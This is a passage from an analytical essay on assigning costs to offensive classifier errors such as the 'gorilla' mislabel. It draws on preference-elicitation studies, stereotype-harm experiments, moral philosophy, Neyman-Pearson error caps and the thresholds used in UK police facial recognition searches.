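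Five rounds, or 20 questions, narrow the range to about 0.03. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and that no method can improve on that rate. Their proof rests on several assumptions:

- The respondent cares only about how often each kind of mistake occurs.
- In the basic version, every further mistake of the same kind is equally bad.
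- The network's probabilities become accurate as the amount of data grows.
- The respondent answers wrongly only when the two classifiers are almost equally good.

The first two are doubtful for dignitary harm because the cost of an error can depend on who is in the photo and on whether the same group has suffered that error before.

Extreme costs also make the search difficult. Every ratio above 99 to 1 corresponds to a threshold between 0.99 and 1. Fourteen rounds, or 56 questions, would find the threshold to within a ten-thousandth, but the respondent would have to choose between classifiers that differ by a few mistakes in many thousands of photos. In Hiranandani and colleagues' error bound, the effect of wrong answers grows with the square root of the margin within which people cannot tell two classifiers apart. A margin of 0.0001 could therefore shift the result by roughly 0.01, the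 width of the entire range from 0.99 to 1.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method only on simulated respondents, each answering according to a hidden cost ratio. The method recovered the ratio, expressed as an angle, to within 0.02 radians, which is too coarse to distinguish a ratio of 50 to 1 from an infinite one. Hiranandani's thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), reports that on two real datasets the search often failed to achieve even this tolerance, because a limited set of test examples yields a limited number of different classifiers.

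Ali and colleagues then ran the first test on real people. Ten volunteers aged 25 to 28 compared systems for diagnosing breast cancer, using charts that showed the results for 100 patients. Each volunteer then answered 15 further questions, which tested whether the costs found in the search predicted their answers.

| Cost of a missed cancer, relative to a false alarm | Number of people | Answers predicted correctly |
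|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 7 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

The predictions were mostly right, but Ali and colleagues had no simpler method to compare them with. The people at the two ends of the table differ by a factor of 17 on a familiar medical question, and the highest ratio the search could have returned was 63. The volunteers also asked for a description of how each mistake would affect a patient, including emotionally. Such a description would matter even more for the gorilla error, because a bar chart of mislabelled photos doesn't show what the label means to the person in the picture.

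The method becomes impractical when there are many labels. One procedure in Hiranandani's thesis finds only a weight for each class, so it cannot single out the gorilla cell. It would take about 28,000 questions for 1,000 labels at a precision of 0.01. A second procedure finds the whole matrix by adjusting the unknowns one at a time, in two passes. It takes 320 questions for three labels, or less than an hour at ten seconds each. For 1,000 labels it takes about 64 million questions, or 85 years of full-time work.

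A designer could instead ask people to compare systems on a few totals, such as grave errors, ordinary errors and missing labels. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends the class-weight procedure to include other quantities, such as money and delay. A designer might add the number of grave errors in the same way. The paper tests the extended procedure only on synthetic data.

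### How stereotyped errors affect people

The most relevant experiments on how people react to a classifier's errors concern gender stereotypes. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied photo search on a phone, where a search for "oven" may return a picture of a woman with no oven in it. They distinguished pragmatic harm, a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group, from experiential harm, the bad feelings people report. They connect experiential harm with dignitary harm.

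In Study 1, 80 people considered the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a standard image collection, and marked those that Americans associate with men or with women. More than half of the respondents marked 13 of the objects, including handbags for women and trucks for men. Nobody marked 18 others, including the keyboard, which earlier researchers had treated as an example of a male stereotype.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether statistics could replace the respondents. One common measure of bias is based on which gender appears more often with an object in the training photos. It classed ovens and wine glasses as male, although respondents associated both with women. A designer who relied on it could therefore increase stereotyped errors while trying to reduce them.

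Study 2 analysed the respondents' explanations. People who agreed that an object was a stereotype often disagreed about why. Their reasons for linking cats with women included the phrase "cat lady" and the use of "cougar" for a woman. The most common reason for calling a stereotype harmful was that it excludes people, as when others look down on a man who cooks dinner. This reason made up 40 percent of the classified answers, while only 10 percent said that the stereotype demeans someone.

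Study 3a tested for pragmatic harm with 600 participants. Each saw a page of eight search results, three of them wrong. In the stereotype-reinforcing version, the search was for "oven" and the wrong results were photos of women. In the stereotype-violating version, they were photos of men. In the neutral version, the search was for "bowl" and the wrong results were the same photos of women. Other participants saw a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes. The study then measured beliefs, such as how competent participants considered women; attitudes, such as respect and pity; and behaviour, through the tags and captions participants wrote for new images. It found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons.

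A single page of search results is a weak test, and Wang and colleagues suspect that such effects build up too slowly for this kind of experiment to detect. But a designer who counted only pragmatic harm would have no reason, based on these results, to assign the oven error a higher cost than the bowl error.

Studies 3b and 4 measured experiential harm. In Study 3b, 50 women and 50 men rated on a scale from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found various errors. In Study 4, 150 women and 150 men did the same for 60 objects from a larger collection, but rated harm such as feeling upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table shows how much higher people rated stereotype-reinforcing errors than the alternative. Asterisks mark differences that are not statistically significant.

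| Reinforcing errors compared with | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors, Study 3b | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18* |
| Violating errors, Study 3b | 0.28* | 0.73 | −0.16* |
| Neutral errors, Study 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Violating errors, Study 4 | −0.04* | 0.25 | −0.34 |

The near-zero average in the last row combines two opposite reactions. Women found it worse when an error reinforced a stereotype, and men found it worse when an error violated one. Men reacted this way mainly to errors involving things people wear, such as lipstick and necklaces. For these items, the reported effects imply that men rated the violating error almost one point worse than the reinforcing one, while women rated it about 0.2 points worse. For other objects, men rated the two kinds of error about the same.

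These figures cannot be used directly in a cost matrix. They are differences on a rating scale, not ratios, and they concern fairly mild stereotypes, so they do not show how much worse the gorilla error is than an ordinary one. The people in the search results were mostly white, and Wang and colleagues do not know whether the findings extend to race. They describe unequal costs for false positives and false negatives as a simplified response to their findings but a possible starting point. They argue that a stricter threshold for certain labels would not be enough, because the harm of an error like the lipstick one depends on who is in the photo.

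### Giving some answers less weight

Study 4 led Wang and colleagues to qualify the principle that we should take people at their word when they report harm. They suggest two explanations for the men's reaction to lipstick and similar labels. Some psychologists hold that men experience manhood as a status they can lose, so a feminine label feels threatening. The ratings might also reflect transphobia, a hostile reaction to someone whose appearance seems not to match their gender. Wang and colleagues conclude that if either explanation is right, "we should down weight these concerns in designing mitigation algorithms".

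A man who is ashamed of being labelled "lipstick" may feel that way because he considers it degrading to look feminine. If the designer assigned a high cost to his shame, the system would avoid the label on photos of anyone it classified as a man. It would often leave the label off men who wear lipstick, and off trans women whom it misclassified as men. A cost meant to protect people's dignity would therefore make the system worse at labelling photos of people who already suffer contempt.

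The objection to discounting answers is that it replaces elicitation with the designer's own judgement. Wang and colleagues offered the two explanations as possibilities but did not test them. If designers may discount answers whenever they suspect a bad motive, the survey will affect the costs only where respondents agree with the designers. Discounting can also affect the wrong people. For a gay man whose classmates mocked him for years as effeminate, the label "lipstick" on his photo repeats an insult with a long history, much as the gorilla label does, but a lower weight on men's answers would also reduce the weight of his.

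However, elicitation always involves some judgement, because the designer decides whom to ask, which errors to show and how to word the question. Hellman's theory also supports Wang and colleagues, because if people's feelings do not settle whether an act demeans someone, ratings of hurt are only evidence about the cost, and a designer may sometimes have reason to set them aside.

The designer might discount answers only when they are inconvenient. To prevent this, the designer can write down the grounds for discounting an answer before collecting any, and publish the costs with and without the discount. Discounting particular reasons would also be fairer than discounting whole groups. Study 2 shows that respondents can explain their answers in a sentence or two, although a single researcher sorted those explanations into categories, which also required judgement.

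### Whose answers count

A designer who counts everyone's answers in full must still combine them, because people will disagree and each cell of a cost matrix holds only one number. Suppose 1,000 people answer the indifference question about the gorilla error. Fifty of them belong to the group that the insult targets, and they say the error is as bad as 1,000 mislabelled dogs. The other 950 say it is as bad as five. For each way of combining the answers, the table shows the resulting cost and the highest probability that a photo shows a person at which the system would still post "gorilla".

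| Way of combining the answers | Cost | Highest acceptable chance of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Median of everyone | 5 | 16.7% |
| Geometric mean of everyone | 6.5 | 13.3% |
| Ordinary mean of everyone | 54.75 | 1.8% |
| Median of the targeted group | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The median is the middle answer, so it would still be 5 if the 50 had said a billion. The geometric mean, a common way to average ratios, also barely reflects their answers. The ordinary mean reflects their answers more but is still less than an eighteenth of their figure, and a single extreme answer can distort it. If one of the 1,000 respondents answered a billion, the mean would exceed a million.

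Averaged ratings hide the disagreement even more. If the 50 rate the error 9 and everyone else rates it 2, the average is 2.35. Majority votes have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues counted an object as a stereotype only if more than half of the respondents marked it, and they acknowledge that this favours the majority's opinion.

Giving priority to the people whom the error depicts avoids this problem, because they know most about what it is like to receive the label. One way is to take the median answer within each group and use the highest median. A survey of the general public will usually include too few members of a small group to give a reliable median. For example, only seven of the 80 participants in Wang and colleagues' Study 1 were Black, so a survey of that size about the gorilla label would have depended on seven people. The designer would have to recruit many more people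 from the group, and they will also disagree among themselves.

Giving priority to the people depicted also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' conclusion about lipstick. The people depicted in that error are men, whose answers Wang and colleagues would give less weight. A designer who gives priority to Black respondents in one case but not to men in the other needs a further principle. One candidate is to give priority only when the error repeats a way in which others have long denied the group equal standing. This would exclude most of the men but not the man whose classmates mocked him, and it relies on a judgement about history that no survey of feelings can provide.

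The designer can also use a small panel, whose members have time to learn a word's history, hear from people it has hurt and explain their conclusions. Researchers already use panels for less sensitive questions. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), five panelists judged the severity of the mistakes that two leading models still made on ImageNet. They acknowledged that their judgements reflected a "biased worldview" and that they were not experts on dogs or other animals.

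Who sits on the panel can determine the result. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, a panel of five people chosen at random has a 77 percent chance of including no one from that group. Reserving seats for the group solves that problem, but the designer then has to decide how many. Suppose the five panelists answer as the 1,000 respondents did and adopt the median of their own answers. The cost of the gorilla error is then 5 if the targeted group has two seats and 1,000 if it has three.

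## Whether an affront can have a finite cost

Some panelists may refuse to name any number for the gorilla error. They may object to giving an insult a cost at all, whatever its size. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Dignity cannot be exchanged for convenience.
2. A finite cost implies that enough convenience would justify an insult.
3. A cost matrix with a finite entry for an insult therefore misdescribes the value of dignity.

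### Price and dignity

The idea that dignity cannot be exchanged goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything has either a price or a dignity. We can replace a thing with a price by something of equal value, but nothing is equivalent to a thing with dignity. Kant was writing about people, not insults, and he didn't think an insult could take a person's dignity away. An insult fails to respect dignity, and some failures are worse than others. A defender of cost matrices can therefore say that the number assigned to an insult measures how bad the failure is rather than what the person is worth.

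The objector can answer that ranking insults from mild to grave still gives no exchange rate between insults and missing labels. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some values have no such rate. He called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. One sign of this is that slightly improving one option does not settle the choice. Suppose a designer cannot say whether finding 5 percent more gorillas is worth one more insult per million photos. If the systems with and without this change were equally good, finding 5.1 percent more would make the changed system better. If the designer still cannot choose, the two were probably not equally good.

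Raz also held that refusing certain exchanges is part of valuing something. Many people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month, but may accept a job that takes them away for as long. They accept the separation without treating companionship as something for sale.

If Raz is right, a finite cost is too precise, but an infinite cost is also wrong. An infinite cost ranks dignity above every amount of convenience, whereas incommensurability means there is no complete ranking.

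Under the expected-cost rule, a finite cost permits only a risk of insulting someone, not a certain insult. If the network assigns probability 1 to a photo showing a person, the label "person" has an expected cost of 0 and "gorilla" has an expected cost of 1,000, so the system never posts "gorilla", however useful that label is for other photos. But if the system takes a one-in-a-million risk on each of a million photos, the chance of at least one insult is 63 percent, so the company knows that it will probably insult somebody, though not whom.

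Societies accept similar risks elsewhere. A higher speed limit saves time and predictably kills some people, yet drivers aren't allowed to run over a pedestrian to save time. Accepting a risk therefore differs from accepting a known harm, but a risk of this kind may still be unacceptable.

### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, in *Protected Values* (1997), defined protected values as values that people refuse to trade for others, especially for money. They found that people who refused such trades tended to be angry at the thought of them and insensitive to quantity, judging a small violation to be as bad as a large one. They suggested that such values come from rules about what one may do rather than from a judgement of the consequences.

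Insensitivity to quantity is a problem for a cost matrix, which assumes that ten insults are ten times as bad as one. But a designer who took this insensitivity literally would see no reason to reduce insults from 1,000 to ten, and the people insulted would surely disagree.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), asked people to judge a hospital administrator deciding whether to save a boy's life. The alternative was either to save the hospital a million dollars, which the researchers called a taboo trade-off, or to save a different child, which they called a tragic trade-off. People judged the administrator more harshly the longer he thought about the money, even if he then saved the boy, but more favourably the longer he spent choosing between the two children. A company may therefore offend people simply by asking how many mislabelled dogs are as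 bad as one racist insult.

Refusals to trade off a value can be less firm than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people who held protected values to think of cases where a trade might be acceptable, and many changed their minds. People also accepted trades more readily when the harm was small and unlikely compared with the benefit. The cost of an error usually applies to an unlikely harm, so someone who would refuse any trade involving an insult that is sure to happen might still accept a tiny risk of one.

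These experiments show how people respond without showing whether they are right, but the results affect how a designer should handle survey answers. Dropping everyone who refuses to name a number removes the people who object most. Recording each refusal as infinity makes the mean infinite, though the median stays finite if fewer than half of respondents refuse.

### The price in every threshold

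Defenders of cost matrices reply that any system with a threshold already implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone has stated it. Suppose a company has never discussed costs but posts "gorilla" only when the network gives that label a probability of at least 99 percent. By the threshold formula, the implied ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99, so the company acts as if an insult were 99 times as bad as a missed gorilla. Anyone who considers this ratio too low should want a higher threshold, so calculating it can help protect dignity.

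This reply doesn't refute Raz. Someone who takes a job away from home also acts as if a month of companionship had a price, but can still deny that salary and companionship are interchangeable. The company might have chosen 99 percent for some other reason, and might have chosen 95 percent for a similar label. The calculation shows what the system will do, which is enough to compare thresholds, but it doesn't prove that anyone accepts the exchange rate.

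The designer could instead assign an insult an infinite cost. Any label with a nonzero probability of insulting someone would then have an infinite expected cost. The softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly zero, so the system would never post "gorilla", even on a photo with a one-in-a-billion chance of showing a person. If every available label could insult somebody, every label would have an infinite expected cost, and the rule would treat a 99 percent chance of an insult the same as a one-in-a-billion chance.

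The designer could instead tell the system to minimise the chance of an insult first and consider ordinary errors only to break ties. But the probabilities of two labels are almost never exactly equal, so ordinary errors would almost never affect the decision. Leaving labels off can also cause dignitary harm, as when a tagger fails to recognise someone in a hijab as a person. If wrongly applying a label and wrongly omitting one both have infinite cost, the system has no basis for choosing between them.

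Another option is to ignore risks below some small level. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith criticised this approach in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two acts may each carry a risk just below the permitted level while their combined risk is above it, so the rule allows each act but forbids doing both. A photo service performs millions of such acts. A cutoff of one in a million also amounts to setting a finite cost of 999,999.

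### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar point about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

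Posting a label resembles accepting a hypothesis, and Rudner's argument explains why the label "gorilla" should need stronger evidence than "terrier". But the argument requires only that a label have more evidence when a mistake would be graver, not that every kind of gravity be measured on a single scale.

The main answer came from Richard Jeffrey, who held in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave decisions to the people who use those probabilities. The same hypothesis about a batch of vaccine may matter to a doctor treating children and a vet treating animals, and the scientist cannot set one standard of evidence that suits both. Jeffrey's view is close to Russell's distinction between a network that passes on probabilities and one whose output leads directly to an action. It also favours post-hoc adjustment,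 since users who assign different costs to errors can share one network.

Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey could reply that a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a statement about it. That defence works less well for a company selling a classifier, because someone has to decide that its probabilities are accurate enough. A test on 3,000 photos may be sufficient for a classifier that inspects belt buckles but not for a photo tagger whose labels can insult people. Even if the network's developers leave others to set the costs of errors, whoever builds the photo app has to post a label or leave it off.

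### Capping the rate of grave errors

A designer can avoid naming a price by setting a maximum rate of grave errors and minimising the other errors within that limit. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the approach for testing hypotheses. Let *G* be the share of photos of people that the system labels "gorilla", and *M* the share of gorillas that it misses. The designer chooses a cap α and looks for the classifier that solves

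$$\text{minimise } M \quad\text{subject to}\quad G \le \alpha$$

Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, explains that some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to cost precisely. Doctors therefore set a minimum accuracy for one class of patients and seek the best accuracy for the other.

The cap still implies a price. A standard way to solve a problem with a limit is to drop the limit and add a penalty for the limited quantity, in this case by minimising

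$$M + \lambda G$$

The number λ is called a multiplier. For the right value of λ, the two problems have the same solution. The second is the expected-cost problem. If photos of people and gorillas are equally common, λ is the cost of labelling a person "gorilla" relative to the cost of missing a gorilla. Otherwise, the implied relative cost is λ times the ratio of gorilla photos to photos of people. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses the same correspondence to solve problems with several capped classes by cost-sensitive methods. A cap of zero corresponds to an infinite cost.

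A price and a cap behave differently when circumstances change. With the price set at 1,000, the weaker network in the earlier bell-curve model labelled 52 people per million as gorillas. The table compares keeping that price with capping the error rate at 52 per million.

| Situation | Price implied by a cap of 52 per million | People labelled "gorilla" per million at a price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
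| Weaker network, photos of gorillas and people equally common | 1,000 | 52 |
| Weaker network, gorillas 100 times as common | 100,000 | 1,500 |
| Weaker network, people 1,000 times as common | 1 | 0.07 |
| Stronger network, equally common | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If a wildlife charity adopts the app and photos of gorillas become 100 times as common, a fixed penalty per insult allows almost 30 times as many insults per million photos of people, because accepting each insult now yields more correct labels. A cap on that rate prevents the increase the objector feared, however useful the label becomes.

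But the cap is too loose when people are much more common than gorillas, or when the network improves. The capped system will insult as many people as the cap allows whenever doing so finds even a few more gorillas. With the stronger network, it treats an insult as less serious than a missed gorilla. A designer can prevent this by setting a penalty for each insult as well as a cap, and applying whichever is stricter about assigning the label.

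There is no separate limit on how many gorillas the photo tagger can fail to label. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, to show that the uncapped error can become large. Missing many gorillas is often acceptable for a photo tagger, but a hospital cannot ignore missed diagnoses in the same way.

With more than two labels, the designer has to choose which errors to cap. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes a version with separate limits for chosen classes, each covering every mistake on that class. Such a limit for "person" would count "dog" the same as "gorilla", just as a class weight does. The designer can instead cap only the share of people labelled "gorilla", which corresponds to raising that one cell in the cost matrix.

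Setting a cap doesn't guarantee that the system will meet it. Suppose a designer tests a classifier on 10,000 photos of people, sets a cap of one in 1,000, and chooses the threshold at which exactly ten photos receive the gorilla label. The true rate has about a 58 percent chance of being above the cap, because the test result may understate it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) offers a method that works with any classifier that produces scores. The designer ranks the scores of held-out photos and picks a threshold strict enough to keep the true rate below the cap with high probability. For that probability to be at least 95 percent with 10,000 photos, at most four can score above the threshold.

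Reusing the training data makes the problem worse. Huang simulated classifiers trained to find 95 percent of cases in the protected class. On average, they found a smaller share in new data because the training method had partly fitted chance features of its examples. Huang's correction estimates this bias by repeatedly splitting the data in half.

The mathematics doesn't determine what α should be. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that researchers have long used a limit of 0.05 in hypothesis testing by convention. Convention would be a poor reason for letting 5 percent of photos of people receive a racist label. A company could instead ask what risk any user should have to accept, whatever the benefit to others. It would not need to claim that one person's humiliation is worth a certain number of gorilla labels, although it should still publish the trade-off the cap implies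 so that people can judge the cap.

### A threshold in police face searches

British police forces faced a similar choice with software that searches the Police National Database. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody photos. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 searches a month. If the suspect is not in the database, every face the software returns belongs to someone else, whom police may then investigate. An innocent person treated as a suspect can lose time or liberty and also suffer an affront.

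Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher similarity threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56 to 14 percent.

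Test results in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) let us estimate the trade-off in such a change. The laboratory searched for the faces of 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 images. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold per 1,000 searches of each kind. The last column gives the highest cost of a false match, measured in missed matches, at which lowering the threshold is worthwhile if the two kinds of search are equally common.

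| Change in threshold | Extra true matches when the person is in the collection | Extra searches with a false match when the person is not | Highest cost of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 55 | 2 | 28 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 16 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 5 | 104 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 3 | 195 | 0.02 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 therefore makes sense only if a false match is less than two-thirds as bad as a missed one. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office said that the operational setting finds a true match, where there is one, in over 99 percent of searches. Based on the laboratory's test, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

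Assigning a low cost to a false match is defensible if it takes only a few minutes of an officer's time and a missed match leaves a rapist free. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigator check every match. But police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators had not known that a match was a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had wrongly questioned.

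The average also hides a large difference between groups. For photos of white women, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 is worthwhile even if a false match counts as much as about 18 missed ones. For photos of Black women, it is worthwhile only if a false match counts less than 0.16 of a missed one. At the 0.80 threshold, searches for women who were not in the collection produced false matches 9.9 percent of the time for Black women and 0.1 percent of the time for white women. The laboratory notes that most of the faces returned belong to the same demographic group as the face in the search, so the extra suspicion falls mainly on other Black women.

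The police chiefs' complaint about lost leads is hard to assess, because a count of leads includes false ones. At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56 to 14 percent means 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. In the laboratory's test, the software found 91.9 percent of true matches and returned no false ones, even at a threshold of 0.90. If the police searches had worked equally well, most of the lost leads would have been false. But the laboratory used mostly good photos, and with blurred pictures from security cameras, the software could miss many more real suspects at the higher threshold. The police database is also about a hundred times as large as the test collection, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike.

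Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. A cap on false matches would put that position into practice. For example, a regulator could require that false matches occur in no more than 1 percent of searches for people not in the database, in every demographic group. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 meets this limit on average, at 0.2 percent, but not for Black women, at 1.2 percent. A threshold of 0.90 meets it for every group but lowers the true match rate by 5.5 percentage points. Forces that wanted a looser cap would have to argue for it openly, and complaints about lost leads would not be enough to change it.

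Auditing the cap would require larger tests. The laboratory's volunteers included only 60 Black women, so there were roughly 590 searches for Black women who were not in the collection. Even if none of those searches produced a false match, a tester could be 95 percent confident only that the false match rate was below about 0.5 percent. The confidence would be lower still because many of the photos showed the same people.

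An auditor would also need to know the test results and the threshold in use. Home Office ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the data protection regulator did not hear of it until late November or early December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

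In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced plans for an independent watchdog, compulsory bias testing and a code of practice. The watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement doesn't set a maximum rate of false matches, so the government and the watchdog could still leave the choice of threshold to the police.

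## Uncertain costs: asking, abstaining and removing labels

A company that cannot settle the cost of a racist label still has to run its photo tagger. Since nobody could specify millions of costs in advance, Russell proposed that the designer build a system that treats them as uncertain. Such a system might occasionally ask the designer whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person for an animal. If the costs were still very uncertain, it might refuse to label some images. Russell only sketched this remedy for image labels, and its parts help in different circumstances.

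### When uncertainty changes the decision

Admitting uncertainty does not by itself change how the system should choose a label. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that labelling a person "gorilla" costs 10 and a 10 percent chance that it costs 10,000. If a photo has a probability *p* of showing a person, the expected cost of posting "gorilla" is

$$p\,(0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 10{,}000) = 1{,}009\,p$$

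This is the same as if the designer were certain that the error costs 1,009. For a single decision that minimises expected cost, only the average of the possible costs matters, not their spread.

Uncertainty about the cost affects which number the designer should enter. The most likely cost is 10, which would let the system post "gorilla" at 91 percent confidence. The average cost is 1,009, which would require 99.9 percent confidence. Almost all of that average comes from a high cost that the designer considers unlikely, so entering the most likely cost would let the system post the label with far too little confidence.

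The average also depends on which error the designer uses as the unit. The calculation above fixes the cost of a missed gorilla at 1. If the designer instead fixes the cost of the insult at 1, a missed gorilla costs either 0.1 or 0.0001, with an average of about 0.09. The insult is then only about 11 times as bad as a missed gorilla, although the designer's beliefs about the ratio are the same. The first calculation is right if the designer knows how much a missing label matters and is unsure only how bad the insult is, which is probably the usual position with the gorilla label.

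A risk-averse company may not want to rely on an average cost. Suppose its tagger insults 100 people in a year. The total cost is 1,000 if each insult costs 10, and 1,000,000 if each costs 10,000. This uncertainty does not average out as the company labels more photos, because the same unknown cost applies to every insult. The company could plan for the worse case by using 10,000, which raises the required certainty to 99.99 percent.

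### What one answer is worth

Uncertainty also matters if the system can ask someone about the costs before it posts a label. Suppose a reliable answer would reveal whether the insult costs 10 or 10,000, and consider a photo with a 2 percent chance of showing a person and a 98 percent chance of showing a gorilla. Without the answer, "gorilla" has an expected cost of 20.18 and "person" has an expected cost of 0.98, so the system posts "person". If the answer is 10, the expected cost of "gorilla" falls to 0.2 and the system posts that instead. If the answer is 10,000, it stays with "person". Before anyone asks, the expected cost of deciding with the answer is

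$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.98 = 0.278$$

The answer is therefore worth 0.98 − 0.278, or about 0.70 of an ordinary error. The table repeats the calculation for other photos.

| Chance that the photo shows a person | Label posted without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Person | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2% | Person | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
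| 0.05% | Gorilla | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.005% | Gorilla | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The answer doesn't help with the first and last photos because the system would post the same label at either cost. It helps only when the chance that the photo shows a person is between about 0.01 and 9 percent. It may prevent an insult for the 0.05 percent photo, and it may allow a correct gorilla label that the system would otherwise withhold for the 2 percent photo.

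One answer applies to every photo where the same confusion is possible. If 100,000 photos resemble the second one, the answer is worth as much as avoiding about 70,000 ordinary errors, which would easily justify a long interview. The system should ask first about the confusions that affect many photos and whose possible costs differ most. Few confusions between terriers would be worth asking about.

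Russell's sample question would not help in this example. If mistaking a dog for a cat costs 1, the error about the person is worse whether it costs 10 or 10,000, so the designer's answer would not rule out either value. It would be more useful to ask whether labelling one person "gorilla" is worse than mislabelling 1,000 dogs. His question is also about animals in general, and a system that applied the answer to every animal label would treat "dog" and "gorilla" alike.

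Unreliable answers are worth much less. Suppose the respondent gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and says that the cost is 10. The chance that it is 10,000 falls from 10 percent to 1.2 percent, but that is enough to keep the average cost at about 132. For the 2 percent photo, "gorilla" would still have an expected cost of 2.6, so the system would post "person" whatever the respondent said, making the answer worthless. If a second respondent independently gave the same answer, the average would fall to about 24, low enough for the system to post "gorilla". This calculation treats disagreement between respondents as error. If two people differ because the insult targets only one of them, asking more people will not reveal a single true cost.

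### Training for costs that arrive later

Sometimes the designer learns the costs only after training the network. Post-hoc adjustment can then apply them, but the designer still has to choose a training loss before knowing them. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, build the loss from a probability distribution over the possible costs.

With two labels, let *c* be the cost of the insult as a share of the two error costs added together. Equal costs give *c* = 0.5, and a ratio of 1,000 to 1 gives *c* = 0.999. This share is also the threshold for posting "gorilla". If the two costs add up to 1, the insult costs *c* and a missed gorilla costs 1 − *c*. Suppose the network gives a photo a probability *p* of showing a gorilla. Once the costs are known, the system will post "gorilla" if *c* is no higher than *p*. If *w(c)* is the weight given to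 each possible value of *c*, the average costs are

$$\text{photo of a person: } \int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc \qquad \text{photo of a gorilla: } \int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

These averages can serve as the training loss. If every value of *c* has the same weight, the loss is half the squared error of the prediction. If the weight is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), the loss on a gorilla photo is −log *p*, which is ordinary cross-entropy. This weighting gives cost ratios between 1 and 10 the same total weight as ratios between 100 and 1,000. Training with cross-entropy therefore partly prepares a network for very unequal costs, even if its designer never considered them.

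*Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) describes experiments with losses based on the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable settings. The first experiments compared 63 such losses on six two-class image tasks, such as telling birds from frogs, with noise added to make the tasks harder. They measured expected cost under 99 distributions of the cost share.

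Training on the same distribution that the test uses rarely gave the best result, and often did not give a competitive one. The most reliable choice was Beta(25, 25), which was among the ten best losses in 53 percent of the comparisons. Under this distribution, neither error is likely to be more than twice as bad as the other. Across nine datasets, it also had the best average rank for accuracy, although its lead was statistically significant only over cross-entropy. Autor and colleagues similarly found that a training loss that reflects people's aims more closely does not necessarily serve them better.

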